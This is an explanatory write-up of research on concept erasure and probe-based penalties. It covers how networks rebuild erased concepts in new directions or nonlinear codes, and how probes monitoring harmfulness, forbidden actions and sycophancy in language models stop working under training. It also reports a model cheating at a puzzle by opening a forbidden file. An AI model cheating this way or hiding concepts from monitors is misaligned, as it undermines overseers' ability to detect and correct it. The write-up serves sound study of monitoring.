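The original copy of gender is still in the first activation. If the engineer removes the eraser after training, the head adds both activations and outputs x + 2z, so gender counts twice as much as it did in the original scores.

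### Deriving the encoder's update

Fel and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, analysed the general version of this network. It has a linear encoder W, a fixed projection P and a linear head w:

h = W_x x + W_z z

ŷ = w·Ph

Now x is a list of core features and z is the concept. W_x contains the encoder's weights for the core features, and W_z is the column of weights for the concept. The eraser is P = I − aaᵀ, where a is the direction that encodes the concept when the engineer fits the eraser.

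Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example, so that the loss is ½E[δ²]. Adding a small vector v to W_z changes the prediction by (w·Pv)z, which equals (Pw·v)z because P is symmetric. The loss therefore changes by E[δz](Pw·v), which means that its gradient with respect to W_z is E[δz]Pw. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with very small steps

dW_z/dt = −E[δz] Pw

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

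The removed part of the old encoding gets no gradient. Since the eraser deletes the direction a, the vector Pw has no component along a, and a·W_z keeps its value from the moment of erasure. The head's weight along a stays the same for a similar reason. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports that gradient descent normally eliminates redundant copies of a feature gradually when the feature is reliably available elsewhere, but the copy that the eraser removes has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves it in place.

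The new encoding grows along Pw, the part of the head's weight vector that remains after the projection. The head already reads the core features along this direction. In the example, Pw is (0, 1), so gender ends up in the same activation as experience.

Growth starts immediately because of the other factor, E[δz]. In a well-trained network, E[δz] is zero before erasure, since otherwise a small change in the weight on the concept would lower the loss. Exact erasure removes βz from the prediction, where β is the concept's coefficient in the best linear prediction. E[δz] then drops to −β, and W_z starts to change at the rate βPw.

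Neither factor depends on how much of the concept got past the eraser, so even a perfect eraser doesn't delay the regrowth here. If growth were proportional to the amount of concept still visible to the head, a perfect eraser would prevent it. When Fel and colleagues tilted the eraser so that it missed part of the concept, the coefficient started to regrow from a different level but at about the same speed.

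With logistic loss and normally distributed inputs, the initial E[δz] is −β times the average slope of the logistic function. That slope is at most ¼, so the initial growth is slower for the same β and Pw, but it starts just as soon.

The derivation assumes that the concept has its own direction before erasure. A two-layer linear network trained from small weights to output a single score normally learns only one direction, x + z in the example, and erasing it would remove all the information the network uses for the task. Fel and colleagues therefore start with an encoder whose columns are perpendicular, as a simple substitute for a pretrained representation.

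### How quickly the reliance returns

The network's reliance on the concept is the coefficient of z in its prediction:

b = w·PW_z

Suppose that the head is fixed, that Pw has length 1 and that the core features are uncorrelated with the concept. Then E[δz] = −(β − b), and the update becomes

db/dt = β − b

b(t) = β(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

Half the reliance returns by t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or after about 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The extra loss caused by the erasure is ½(β − b)², so three quarters of it is gone by then. Training the head as well speeds up the regrowth, because the head can put more weight on activations that now contain the concept.

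Correlation between the concept and the core features gives training another way to reduce the loss. Suppose that there is one core feature, experience, and its correlation with gender is ρ. After the erasure, training can bring gender back, or it can give experience extra weight as a substitute. Let p be the extra weight on experience and q = b − β be the missing weight on gender. With both learning at rate 1,

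dp/dt = −(p + ρq)

dq/dt = −(q + ρp)

Adding the two equations shows that p + q shrinks at the rate 1 + ρ, and subtracting them shows that p − q shrinks at the rate 1 − ρ. Since p starts at 0 and q at −β,

b(t)/β = 1 − ½(e^(−(1+ρ)t) + e^(−(1−ρ)t))

p(t)/β = ½(e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t))

At a high correlation, training has a fast phase and a slow one. In the fast phase, about half the reliance on gender returns while experience takes over much of the rest. In the slow phase, the extra weight moves from experience back to gender. Fel and colleagues suggest stopping between the two, when the weight on experience peaks:

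t_stop = ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) / (2ρ)

The table below shows this calculation for four correlations. The last column gives the reliance that an uncorrelated concept would have regained by the time the excess loss fell to the same level.

| Correlation ρ | Stopping time | Reliance regained | Excess loss left | Reliance at the same loss if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 62% | 11% | 67% |
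| 0.8 | 1.37 | 58% | 6% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 55% | 4% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 1.93 | 53% | 2% | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.9, stopping at t = 1.64 leaves about 55 per cent of the original reliance and 4 per cent of the excess loss. At 0.5, stopping early has hardly any benefit. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, because a short run can end before the slow phase restores the rest of the reliance.

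These numbers come from a simplified calculation that assumes squared loss, standardised inputs, exact erasure, extremely small training steps, and fixed, equal learning rates for the two coefficients. The full two-layer model initially learns the core features faster than the concept, so Fel and colleagues describe equal rates as essentially the worst case for early stopping. They have no closed formula for logistic loss, but they report the same two phases in simulations.

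At ρ = 0.9, the eraser in this calculation also fails to achieve linear guardedness, because it deletes only the gender direction. A probe can still predict gender from experience with an R² of 0.81. Deleting the full covariance direction would remove some of the experience signal too.

Lower reliance doesn't necessarily make the scores fairer either. At the stopping point, the weight on experience has grown by 0.40β. Together with the 0.55β of direct weight on gender that has returned, this restores about nine tenths of the covariance with gender that the score lost at erasure. Early stopping makes sense if experience is a legitimate basis for the score and only the direct use of gender is a problem, but it does little to give men and women similar scores.

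### Residual networks have more places to rebuild

Most large networks, including transformers, are residual networks. Each block reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. Fel and colleagues placed the eraser after one of these blocks and calculated the gradient for every block below it.

Each block adds its output to the stream, and the gradient from above passes through later additions unchanged. Every block below the eraser therefore receives the same signal, δP∇F, plus any gradient that reaches it through the computations in between. Here F is everything above the eraser, and ∇F is the direction in the stream that raises the prediction fastest.

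Suppose that a block ends with a linear map applied to some internal features g, as attention and feed-forward blocks do. If the network above is approximately linear with weights w, the direct path adds this term to the update of the map:

−(Pw) E[δg]ᵀ

With squared loss and a concept independent of the core features, E[δg] is approximately −β Cov(g, z) just after an exact erasure. Training therefore pushes any block whose internal features covary with the concept to write the concept along Pw, however far below the eraser the block is.

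Much less of the old encoding stays frozen than in the two-layer model. The component along a receives no gradient only in the output map of the last block before the eraser. Earlier blocks can keep writing the concept along a, and later blocks can read it there and copy it into a direction that the eraser lets through. Blocks after the eraser can write along a again, because the projection acts at only one point in the stream.

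### The rebuild in a small residual network

Fel and colleagues tested this in a network with 32 activations in the stream, one ReLU block below the eraser and one above it, followed by a linear head. The inputs were six core features and one concept, all independent and normally distributed. The probability that the label was 1 rather than 0 depended on a weighted sum of the seven inputs, in which the concept had a weight of 2.

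The network first trained for 10,000 steps without an eraser. A fixed eraser then projected out the covariance direction, estimated from 20,000 examples, while every weight continued training for another 6,000 steps. The experiment was repeated with five random seeds.

By step 100, a newly fitted linear probe predicted the concept from the erased stream with an R² of 1.00, and task accuracy had returned to the highest possible level. Fel and colleagues then replaced the old projection with one along the current covariance direction and tested the network again. The table gives task accuracy.

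| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best possible with all seven inputs | 79.2% |
| Best possible without the concept | 60.8% |
| Just after a fresh erasure, in the first 1,000 steps | 42–56% |
| Just after a fresh erasure, in the last 2,000 steps | 57–60% |

The fresh erasure lowered accuracy below that of a good classifier that had never seen the concept, so it must also have removed or disrupted core features. The damage was much smaller later in training. Fel and colleagues explain that the head keeps changing, and the core and concept directions slowly move apart.

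The first erasure also left a weak nonlinear code, at 8 to 10 per cent of the stream's overall size. With the eraser fixed, this code shrank to 5 or 6 per cent. Fel and colleagues attribute the drop to the new linear encoding, which made the nonlinear code unnecessary. Refitting the eraser often enough can make the nonlinear code grow instead.

They also tested the effect of projecting out the probe direction instead. In the trained network, the probe direction's cosine similarity with the covariance direction was only 0.27 to 0.52. After this projection, a new linear probe still had an R² of 1.00 and task accuracy was still 79 per cent, so the concept had not been erased and did not need to be rebuilt.

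### Why a fresh erasure damages the core features

The two-activation screener shows how the overlap causes the damage. After the rebuild, the representation before the eraser is (z, x + z), and its covariance direction is (1, 1). If a projection along this direction replaces the old eraser, the representation becomes

(−x/2, x/2)

The head still adds the two activations, so every applicant gets a score of 0. The representation still encodes experience, though, and a new head could recover it.

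The result can be even worse if the concept had a large weight. Suppose the original scores were x + 2z, so the head has weights (2, 1). After the rebuild the representation is (z, x + 2z), and a fresh projection turns it into (−0.4x, 0.2x). The head then outputs −0.6x, which ranks the most experienced applicants last. A reversal like this could explain why accuracy in the residual network sometimes fell below 50 per cent.

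The damage also depends on the choice of eraser. In the screener with scores x + z, LEACE fitted to (z, x + z) would use the first activation to subtract gender from both, leaving (0, x). The old head would then output x, the best possible score without gender. LEACE can do this only because the first activation still contains a clean copy of gender. Fel and colleagues used an orthogonal projection in the residual experiment, so a more careful fresh erasure might reduce accuracy less than they found.

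### A penalty along a fixed direction

Fel and colleagues also looked for re-encoding in large pretrained networks, but most of those experiments used penalties. An eraser changes the representation directly. A penalty leaves it in place and adds a term to the training loss, such as

λE[(∇s·v)²]

where s is the network's score, v is the concept direction and ∇s·v is how much the score changes as the representation moves along v. The penalty discourages the layers above from using the concept along v. For a linear head, training with an infinitely strong penalty follows the same path as training with a projection. At finite strength, the network can keep some of its reliance on v if that lowers the task loss enough.

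One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. All 2,066 training birds appeared on the background that matched their class, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The test images showed each bird on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

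The researchers trained all of DINOv2 on this task. To estimate the background direction, they took 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and calculated the difference between the average representations for the two backgrounds. Without a penalty, this direction barely moved during training and worst-group accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. With a penalty along the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, while the background direction moved away from the original one.

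The penalty therefore worked to some extent, even though the encoding of the background moved to another direction. This may be because the birds also predict the training labels and can replace the background, as a highly correlated core feature can in the linear model. Once the network predicts the labels well from the birds, little error remains to make it encode the background again.

In runs with ten seeds, Fel and colleagues held the penalised direction fixed for 5,000 steps at a time, using a version of the penalty that multiplies ∇s·v by the representation's position along v. During those intervals, the classifier's dependence on the current background direction grew again. This is better evidence that the classifier uses the background in its new form than the background direction's movement, which doesn't show this.

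### Fixed probes in language models

Fel and colleagues also used a linear probe for harmfulness to train two language models not to give harmful answers. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed. The training loss went up whenever the probe detected harmfulness in the model's activations, so training could lower the loss by changing either the answers or the activations.

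With the probe held fixed, the models' harmfulness on a standard set of prompts fell only from about 0.7 to 0.53–0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64, but a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.84–0.86. This pattern would be expected if the models had re-encoded harmfulness in another direction, although each configuration had only one seed.

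A reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen3.5-9B had a different outcome. The model could cheat at a number puzzle by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer, and a fixed probe for forbidden actions lowered its reward. When training also sent gradients through the probe to the activations, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent by update 150, while a new linear probe reached at least 97 per cent. When training used the probe's score only as a reward, the original probe's accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. Both versions nearly eliminated cheating, so a probe can stop working even when training changes the behaviour as intended.

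### Sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B

OLMo-3-7B becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice answers that the model changed after a user challenged them. A language model used as a judge classified fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples as sycophantic, and filtering the data helped little. Penalising the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving most of what DPO taught.

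They estimated the original direction from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly, then either gave in to a challenge or held firm. They then tracked how well this direction distinguished the two kinds of reply over 975 steps of penalised training. Its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear probe separated them perfectly throughout. The part of the current sycophancy direction perpendicular to the original grew early in training, then levelled off at a smaller size than the part along the original.

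Fel and colleagues present this as another case of re-encoding, but the evidence is weaker than in the small residual network. They recomputed the penalised direction every ten steps and blended it with the previous one instead of keeping it fixed, and used the original direction only for monitoring. They also measured a single run, with no unpenalised run for comparison, so ordinary DPO could account for part of the 0.05 drop.

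The test replies came from a few templates, which limits what the new probe's perfect score shows. Replies that gave in used phrases like "I stand corrected", and replies that held firm used phrases like "I stand by my answer". A linear probe might separate them by wording without detecting whatever makes the model give in.

Fel and colleagues found that the new sycophancy component overlapped little with the main changes from DPO. Its cosine similarity with the average difference between the preferred and rejected replies stayed below 0.043. In the linear model, by contrast, the concept returns along the direction that the head uses for the task. Erasing the new component might therefore do less damage than in the linear model, though they didn't test this.

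Keeping the penalty direction fixed also prevented the increase in sycophancy in their main comparison of training methods. This is consistent with the theory, in which how much of the concept is rebuilt depends on how strongly the task error correlates with it and how long training continues. The run used a learning rate of one millionth and fewer than 1,000 steps, so it may have ended before much of the model's reliance on the concept returned.

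To find out which layers had changed, Fel and colleagues copied blocks from a penalised model into a model trained with ordinary DPO. The penalty acted on layer 17 of 32. Copying a single block reproduced at most 20 per cent of the penalty's reduction in sycophancy if the block came from below that layer, and none if it came from above. Copying five consecutive blocks ending at layer 17 or 18 reproduced up to 76 per cent, with average benchmark scores within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's. The changes therefore lie mostly in the last few blocks before the penalty. This fits the prediction that training acts on the blocks below an intervention, but the experiment traced only the reduction in sycophancy to these blocks and doesn't show which blocks wrote the new component.

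## Training with an eraser that is refitted repeatedly

A fixed eraser fails because training rebuilds the concept in another direction. Refitting the eraser periodically to the current representation deletes the new encoding too, but each refit also brings back the error that caused the rebuilding. The predictions are missing the concept again, so the error correlates with it, and the encoder starts to represent the concept in whatever direction the head can still use. The next refit deletes that encoding, and the cycle repeats.

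This cycle could continue throughout training. It could also end when the network encodes the concept nonlinearly, so that the eraser can't delete it, or when the network loses the core features because the rebuilt concept overlaps with them. Fel and colleagues observed all three outcomes in small networks.

### Refitting in the two-activation screener

In the screener from the previous section, the representation is (z, x), where z is gender and x is experience. The past scores are x + z, and a fixed head adds the two activations. The first eraser deletes the direction (1, 0). Training then changes the representation to (z, x + bz), where b is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten.

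The covariance direction is now (1, b). If the engineer refits the eraser and projects out this direction, the score becomes

ŷ = x(1 − b)/(1 + b²)

Gender is gone from the score, but experience has lost weight too. Its coefficient is 0.89 if the eraser is refitted after one step, 0.24 after ten steps, and 0 after a complete rebuild.

Refitting more often hardly helps. If the engineer refits after every step, each refit does less damage, but the coefficient after ten steps is still only 0.26, even though the encoder compensates by strengthening the experience signal. The encoder adds gender along the part of the head's weight vector that survives the projection, so the gender direction turns a little further towards the head's weights at every step, and the eraser turns with it. When the gender direction coincides with the head's weights, the eraser deletes everything the head uses.

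The encoder then receives no gradient, and refitting produces the same eraser. The network and the eraser have converged jointly, in the strict sense defined at the start, but every applicant gets the same score. In the adversarial game with one weight on each side, by contrast, the weights kept circling. A head that also trains can delay this outcome by learning to extract experience from directions the eraser does not remove, but the gender signal then starts to grow along those directions too.

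### How the outcome depends on the refit interval

The residual network from the previous section has a ReLU block above the eraser, which makes a nonlinear code possible. Fel and colleagues trained a network of this kind for 6,000 steps after the first erasure, using one random seed and varying the interval between refits. They then repeated the experiment with five seeds at an interval of 20 steps. The table shows the results late in training.

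| Experiment | Steps between refits | Linear probe R² | Accuracy just after a fresh erasure | Best possible accuracy | Best possible without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, one seed | 10 or fewer | at most 0.014 | 80% | 80.6% | 65.2% |
| Sweep, one seed | 20 or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 50% | 80.6% | 65.2% |
| Repeat, five seeds | 20 | 0.12–0.27 | 78.8–79.0% | 79.2% | 60.8% |

When the sweep used long intervals between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept in each interval, and a linear probe could read the concept well. A fresh erasure then reduced accuracy to chance, well below the 65.2 per cent that a classifier could reach from the core features alone. Fel and colleagues explain that each refit came early in a rebuild, when the concept still shared a direction with some of the core features. Because accuracy was measured before training could repair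 any of the damage, the drop doesn't show that the core features had disappeared from the representation.

When the eraser was refitted at short intervals, the concept was almost undetectable with the linear probe, and a fresh erasure barely changed accuracy. The network was still using the concept, since it could not have reached 80 per cent accuracy without it. A small neural network trained as a probe could predict the concept with an R² of 0.99. The part of the erased stream that encoded the concept nonlinearly had grown from 4 per cent of the stream's overall size to about 29 per cent.

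### Two experiments that disagree about 20 steps

The five-seed run began much like the long-interval runs. For the first 500 steps, a linear probe fitted just before each refit had an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98. Accuracy after a fresh erasure was close to the best possible without the concept, so the network depended on the concept's linear encoding.

Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after a fresh erasure rose to within one point of the best possible in all five networks, and it stayed there. The nonlinear code grew over the same period from 8 or 9 per cent of the stream to about 27 per cent. By the end, a nonlinear probe had an R² of 0.95 or 0.96.

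In the one-seed sweep, by contrast, the network rebuilt the signal linearly when the eraser was refitted every 20 steps, and accuracy was at chance after a fresh erasure. Fel and colleagues cite both results without reconciling them. An unlucky seed may explain the difference, though all five seeds agreed in the repeat. The tasks also differed: the core features alone allowed 65.2 per cent accuracy in the sweep but only 60.8 per cent in the repeat.

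The explanation for the damage also fits the five-seed run poorly. If refitting every 20 steps removed core features because the refits came too early in the rebuild, accuracy after a fresh erasure should have dropped far below 60.8 per cent in the first few hundred steps, but it stayed at about 60 per cent or higher.

The five-seed run is better evidence about this interval, but the boundary between 10 and 20 steps in the sweep is unlikely to carry over to other networks, because the number of steps matters only relative to how fast the network rebuilds the erased signal. That speed depends on the learning rate and on how much task error the erasure causes.

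### Where the nonlinear code comes from

A single ReLU unit already produces a nonlinear code. Suppose that the unit's input is a + b, where a comes from the core features and b from the concept. Half the difference between its outputs at b and at −b isolates the part that changes sign with the concept. Since ReLU(u) = ½(u + |u|), this part is

½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] = ½b + ½m

where

m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab/max(|a|, |b|)

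When a is larger than b in absolute value, m equals b for positive a and −b for negative a. The part of the output that changes with the concept is therefore b when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. For example, raising b from −1 to 1 raises the output from 2 to 4 if a = 3, but leaves it at 0 if a = −3.

The unit passes on half of b on average over positive and negative a. A linear eraser deletes this average and leaves ½m, which is half of b with a sign that depends on a. If a is symmetric around zero and independent of b, the two signs are equally common and cancel, so a linear probe detects nothing. A nonlinear probe can use a to undo the sign. The X-shaped representation (c, zc) encoded gender in the same way.

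A layer combines many such units. Suppose that their inputs are sa + b, where s varies between units like a standard normal variable, and that the next layer weights each unit by s. Each unit's output is

ReLU(sa + b) = ½[sa + b + max(|sa|, |b|) + m(sa, b)]

After multiplication by s, the second and third terms average to zero, because they are the same for s and −s. The first contributes ½a. Integration by parts gives the average of the whole expression, a·P(sa + b > 0), where P is the probability over s. Rearranging gives

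E[s·m(sa, b)] = a·erf(b/(√2|a|)) ≈ ab/√(πa²/2 + b²)

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The approximation is never off by more than 12 per cent. The layer's code is therefore roughly the product of the concept and a core feature, divided by a measure of their combined size.

Fel and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the trained residual networks. The formula multiplies the concept by weighted sums of the six core features and divides by the length of the input vector. Just after a fresh erasure at the end of training, it explained 92 to 94 per cent of the variance of the code, and two or three such products accounted for most of that variance.

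### The code is there before training

The derivation doesn't require trained weights, so any ReLU layer that mixes the concept with core features should produce some of this code. Fel and colleagues checked this by erasing the covariance direction in untrained networks. Linear probes could not recover the concept, but nonlinear probes recovered it with an R² of 0.94 or 0.95. A combination of the 32 units in the block below the eraser also approximated the product of the concept and a randomly chosen core direction, with an R² of 0.96 or 0.97 on new data.

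A nonlinear probe is therefore a poor measure of what refitting changed, because it did almost as well on an untrained network as on one trained for thousands of steps with refits. Refitting changed the size of the code and whether the block above the eraser could use it.

### Why the code grows slowly, and why refits help it

The linear encoding starts growing at once because the head already has weights that can decode it. At the start, the block above has no such weights for the nonlinear code. Strengthening the code barely affects the loss until the block can decode it, and learning to decode it makes little difference while the code is too weak to be useful.

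A simple model shows how much this matters. Let g be the strength of the code and r the strength of its reader, so that their contribution to the prediction is gr. While the task error remains large, gradient descent changes them at the rates

dg/dt = r, dr/dt = g

If g and r both start at 0.01, their product initially grows at a rate of 0.0002, while a linear encoding read by a head weight of length 1 grows at a rate of 1. But g and r reinforce each other, so they grow exponentially and reach 1 at about t = 4.6.

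Each refit resets the linear encoding to zero but leaves most of the code and its reader in place, so the code can build up over many refits.

The interval between refits determines how strong the incentive is. In the linear model from the previous section, the missing reliance on the concept shrinks as e⁻ᵗ after each erasure, so its average over an interval of length T is (1 − e⁻ᵀ)/T of the original reliance. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average is 95 per cent when the eraser is refitted every 10 steps, 63 per cent for every 100 and 10 per cent for every 1,000. When refits are rare, the linear encoding keeps the task error low most of the time, so a nonlinear code has little error to correct.

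A fixed eraser had the opposite effect. The code shrank because the rebuilt linear encoding was always available, and frequent refits prevent that.

Once the network can use the code, a refit no longer raises the task error much. The error then no longer correlates strongly with the concept, so the network rebuilds the linear signal more slowly. The rebuilding didn't stop completely in the five-seed run, where a linear probe still had an R² of 0.12 to 0.27 just before each refit.

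### Why a linear head can't use the code

The code has zero covariance with the concept, and so does any weighted sum of its activations. Just after an exact erasure, if the head has fitted the core features exactly and the loss is squared error, the prediction error is −βz. Adding a small multiple ε of a weighted sum u of the code changes the loss, to first order, by

εE[−βzu] = −εβE[zu] = 0

A linear head therefore gains nothing from the code, however strong it is.

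A ReLU block above the eraser can still use the code's response to the concept because the block's own response also depends on the core features. Suppose that the code changes by +½ per unit of the concept when the core feature a is positive and by −½ when a is negative. The code's average response to the concept is then zero, and the eraser guarantees nothing more than that. If the block multiplies the code by +1 when a is positive and by −1 when a is negative, the output rises by ½ per unit of the concept in both cases.

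Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the upper block, so that a linear head read the erased stream directly. They trained the smaller network to its own starting point and refitted its eraser every 20 steps. After about 600 steps, accuracy was 50 or 51 per cent with either the current eraser or a fresh one, and the output was nearly constant. The core features alone allow 60.8 per cent, so a network trained without the concept would have done better.

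This happens in the two-activation screener. Each rebuild follows the direction through which the head reads the core features, and each refit deletes part of those features. In a related run with refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept at that layer with an R² of 0.93, but the network had no way to use it, and task accuracy was 50 per cent.

### LEACE inside DINOv2

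A similar pattern appears in a much larger network. In one Waterbirds experiment, Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 with LEACE erasing the background after block 9. At that layer, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, while nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Both linear probes worked again within two layers.

The nonlinear probes were detecting the difference in spread that LEACE leaves behind, and the next layers turned it back into a linear signal.

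It isn't clear how much of this difference training created, because LEACE also leaves a difference in frozen networks. Finding out would require a comparison with a frozen network at block 9. Fel and colleagues say only that the background information is in the covariances, not that DINOv2 uses the exact code from the small network.

They refitted LEACE at the last layer at every training step, in both DINOv2 and ResNet-50, an older image network. Below the eraser, a linear probe could still read the background with an AUROC above 0.96, and a nonlinear probe never did better by more than 0.004. They conclude that no nonlinear code formed there. But the linear probe was already almost perfect, which left the nonlinear probe little room to improve, so this comparison could miss a nonlinear code that coexisted with the linear one.

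Their main comparison of methods is stronger evidence. When they tested the last layer after erasure, both the original linear probe and a refitted nonlinear probe failed.

Fel and colleagues attribute the absence of a code at the last layer to a linear readout, which couldn't have used one. However, they describe the readout for trainable encoders in the main comparison as a three-layer nonlinear network. If that readout was nonlinear, a nonlinear readout above the eraser may be necessary for such a code to form, but it isn't sufficient.

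Repeated LEACE at the last layer increased the overlap between the background direction and the direction that distinguished landbirds from waterbirds, as the theory predicts. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2. At a cosine of 0.44, removing the background direction by orthogonal projection would also delete 19 per cent of the squared length of the difference between the birds. LEACE uses an oblique projection, which may do less damage.

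Training also did not require the encoder to discard the background. The difference between the average land and water representations kept 86 per cent of its original length in ResNet-50 and 90 per cent in DINOv2. In ResNet-50, the component of this difference perpendicular to its original direction became larger than the component along that direction within 20 steps, but in DINOv2 the component along the original direction remained larger.

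### Refreshing a penalty can work

The results are more encouraging for penalties. The ten-seed Waterbirds runs from the previous section used a penalty called Gradient × Input at the last layer of DINOv2. It penalises the square of

(∇s·v)(h·v)

where ∇s·v is the score's sensitivity to the background direction v, and h·v is the representation's position along v. Fel and colleagues recomputed v every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps.

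When the eraser was refitted every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to 95 per cent after the first refit and stayed there. The classifier depended less on the current background direction in each successive period. With refits every 5,000 steps, the regrowth already described came with sharper drops in accuracy after each refit.

Frequent refreshing therefore kept up with the rebuild, but the runs differed in length, which weakens the comparison. Every run covered five refresh periods, so the run refreshed every 50 steps lasted only about 250 steps, while the run refreshed every 5,000 steps lasted about 25,000. The 250-step run may have ended before slower changes could develop.

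Waterbirds is also an easier case than the residual network, where the concept was independent of the core features and losing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On Waterbirds, the network can bring its training loss back down by using the birds instead.

### When the encoder discards the concept

The Gradient × Input penalty can also make the encoder store less of the concept. Because the penalty is a product, training can reduce it either by making the readout less sensitive to the background or by bringing every representation's position along v closer to zero.

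In DINOv2, training made the background harder for both linear and nonlinear probes to detect. The AUROC of new probes of both kinds fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe was never ahead by more than 0.02, so the background had not moved into a code that only the nonlinear probe could detect. But 0.84 is still far above chance, so much of the information remained.

Fel and colleagues prevented this by stopping the gradient through h·v, so that only the readout could lower the penalty. As they let more of that gradient through, the original probe kept working up to a critical point and then abruptly lost accuracy. The critical point came earlier with stronger penalties.

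With the same penalty, however, the background remained linearly readable throughout in ResNet-50. At block 9 of DINOv2, worst-group accuracy reached 85.9 per cent while the original probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The form of the penalty allows the encoder to discard the concept, but the architecture and the layer affect whether it does.

### A refitted probe in language models

In one version of the harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues refitted the linear probe after every update and sent gradients through it to the activations. After 50 updates, harmfulness had fallen to 0.05–0.07, much further than with a fixed probe, but the models answered only 36 to 52 per cent of a set of safe prompts, down from 98 per cent before training.

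Refitting the eraser after every update did not produce a nonlinear code here. After a longer run of 400 updates, the original probe for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 at every layer tested. A small neural network scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as for a model trained without the harmfulness penalty.

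This doesn't contradict the results from the residual network, because the probe supplied a training loss and never deleted anything from the activations. Later layers could still read harmfulness linearly, so there was less pressure to encode it another way. The penalty also weakened somewhat during long runs, because the activations grew until many tokens exceeded a size limit above which the training loss excluded them. Each configuration was run with only one seed.

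Movement of the harmfulness direction is also weak evidence of a continuing cycle. The direction turned by up to 62 degrees in Mistral when gradients passed through the probe. But it also turned by about 50 degrees when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the reward, and in that case the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### A nonlinear eraser might only extend the cycle

If the concept has moved into a product code, an eraser that also removes differences in covariance might delete it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that, after nonlinear erasure on biographies, three further kinds of probe predicted gender with accuracy within 3.1 points of always guessing the larger group, while accuracy on profession was 73 to 75 per cent. These tests measure only the erased representations, not how a network would change if it continued training with such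 an eraser in place.

Fel and colleagues point out that nothing in their analysis rules out codes based on more complicated interactions. For example, let a₁ and a₂ be independent standard normal core features, independent of z, and let the representation be

(a₁, a₂, za₁a₂)

Both genders have the same average representation and the same covariances, so an eraser that uses only averages and covariances changes nothing. But the product of the three activations is za₁²a₂², which has the same sign as z. Such a code would probably be slower to learn than a product of two features, and whether gradient descent would find it is an open question.

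### Does the cycle ever converge?

Training with a repeatedly refitted eraser can converge. In the two-activation screener with a fixed head, the weights stop changing and every refit returns the same eraser, but the screener reaches this state by losing all the information that the head could use. The residual network with a linear head also settled at a nearly constant output.

The long-interval runs in the sweep come closest to supporting the claim, because the network was still rebuilding a linear encoding after thousands of steps. But these runs used one seed and ended after 6,000 steps, and the five-seed experiment had a different outcome at an interval of 20 steps.

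In the five-seed run, task accuracy settled, but each refit still removed some linear signal, so the network and eraser had not converged together. With refits every 10 steps or fewer, that signal almost disappeared. The concept's linear readability then stayed near zero, while accuracy after a fresh erasure was 80 per cent, almost 15 points higher than any classifier could reach without the concept.

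## What tests support a claim that a concept has been removed

An engineer who says "we removed gender from the screener" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own test: that one particular probe can no longer predict gender, that no probe of a stated class can predict it at a given layer, or that the screener no longer uses it.

| Claim | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
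| A given probe no longer reads the concept | Apply that probe, unchanged, to new examples | Its AUROC is clearly above or below 0.5 |
| No probe of a stated class reads it at this layer | Fit new probes of that class to the current representation | One of them beats the best constant guess on new examples |
| The model no longer uses it | Change the concept in the input, or compare the model with one that has no access to the concept | The output changes, or the model does better than any model could without the concept |

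Failed probes can't prove that every probe of a given class would fail to recover the concept, because the next one might succeed and refute the claim. For linear probes, a theorem by Belrose and colleagues provides the proof if the representation and the concept have zero covariance, at least on the sample used to compute the covariance. For nonlinear probes, the evidence is usually just a list of probes that failed, so the list should include several different kinds.

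A model can also stop using a concept that a probe can still detect. On Waterbirds, ordinary training left DINOv2 with a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Fel and colleagues raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent by penalising the classifier's use of the background. Under three of their penalties, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly at the last layer. Conversely, deleting a probe's direction in Pythia-70M weakened the probe but did not impair the model's recitation of memorised texts.

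### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues sort tests of readability into five levels, according to how much of the original probe the tester may change:

1. Reuse the original linear probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Fit a probe at another layer of the same model.
5. Use a different model to examine the input or the output.

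For the first three levels, the probe has to read the activations after the eraser. In the screener with a fixed eraser, a probe placed before the eraser would detect the old copy of gender and would not measure what the head receives.

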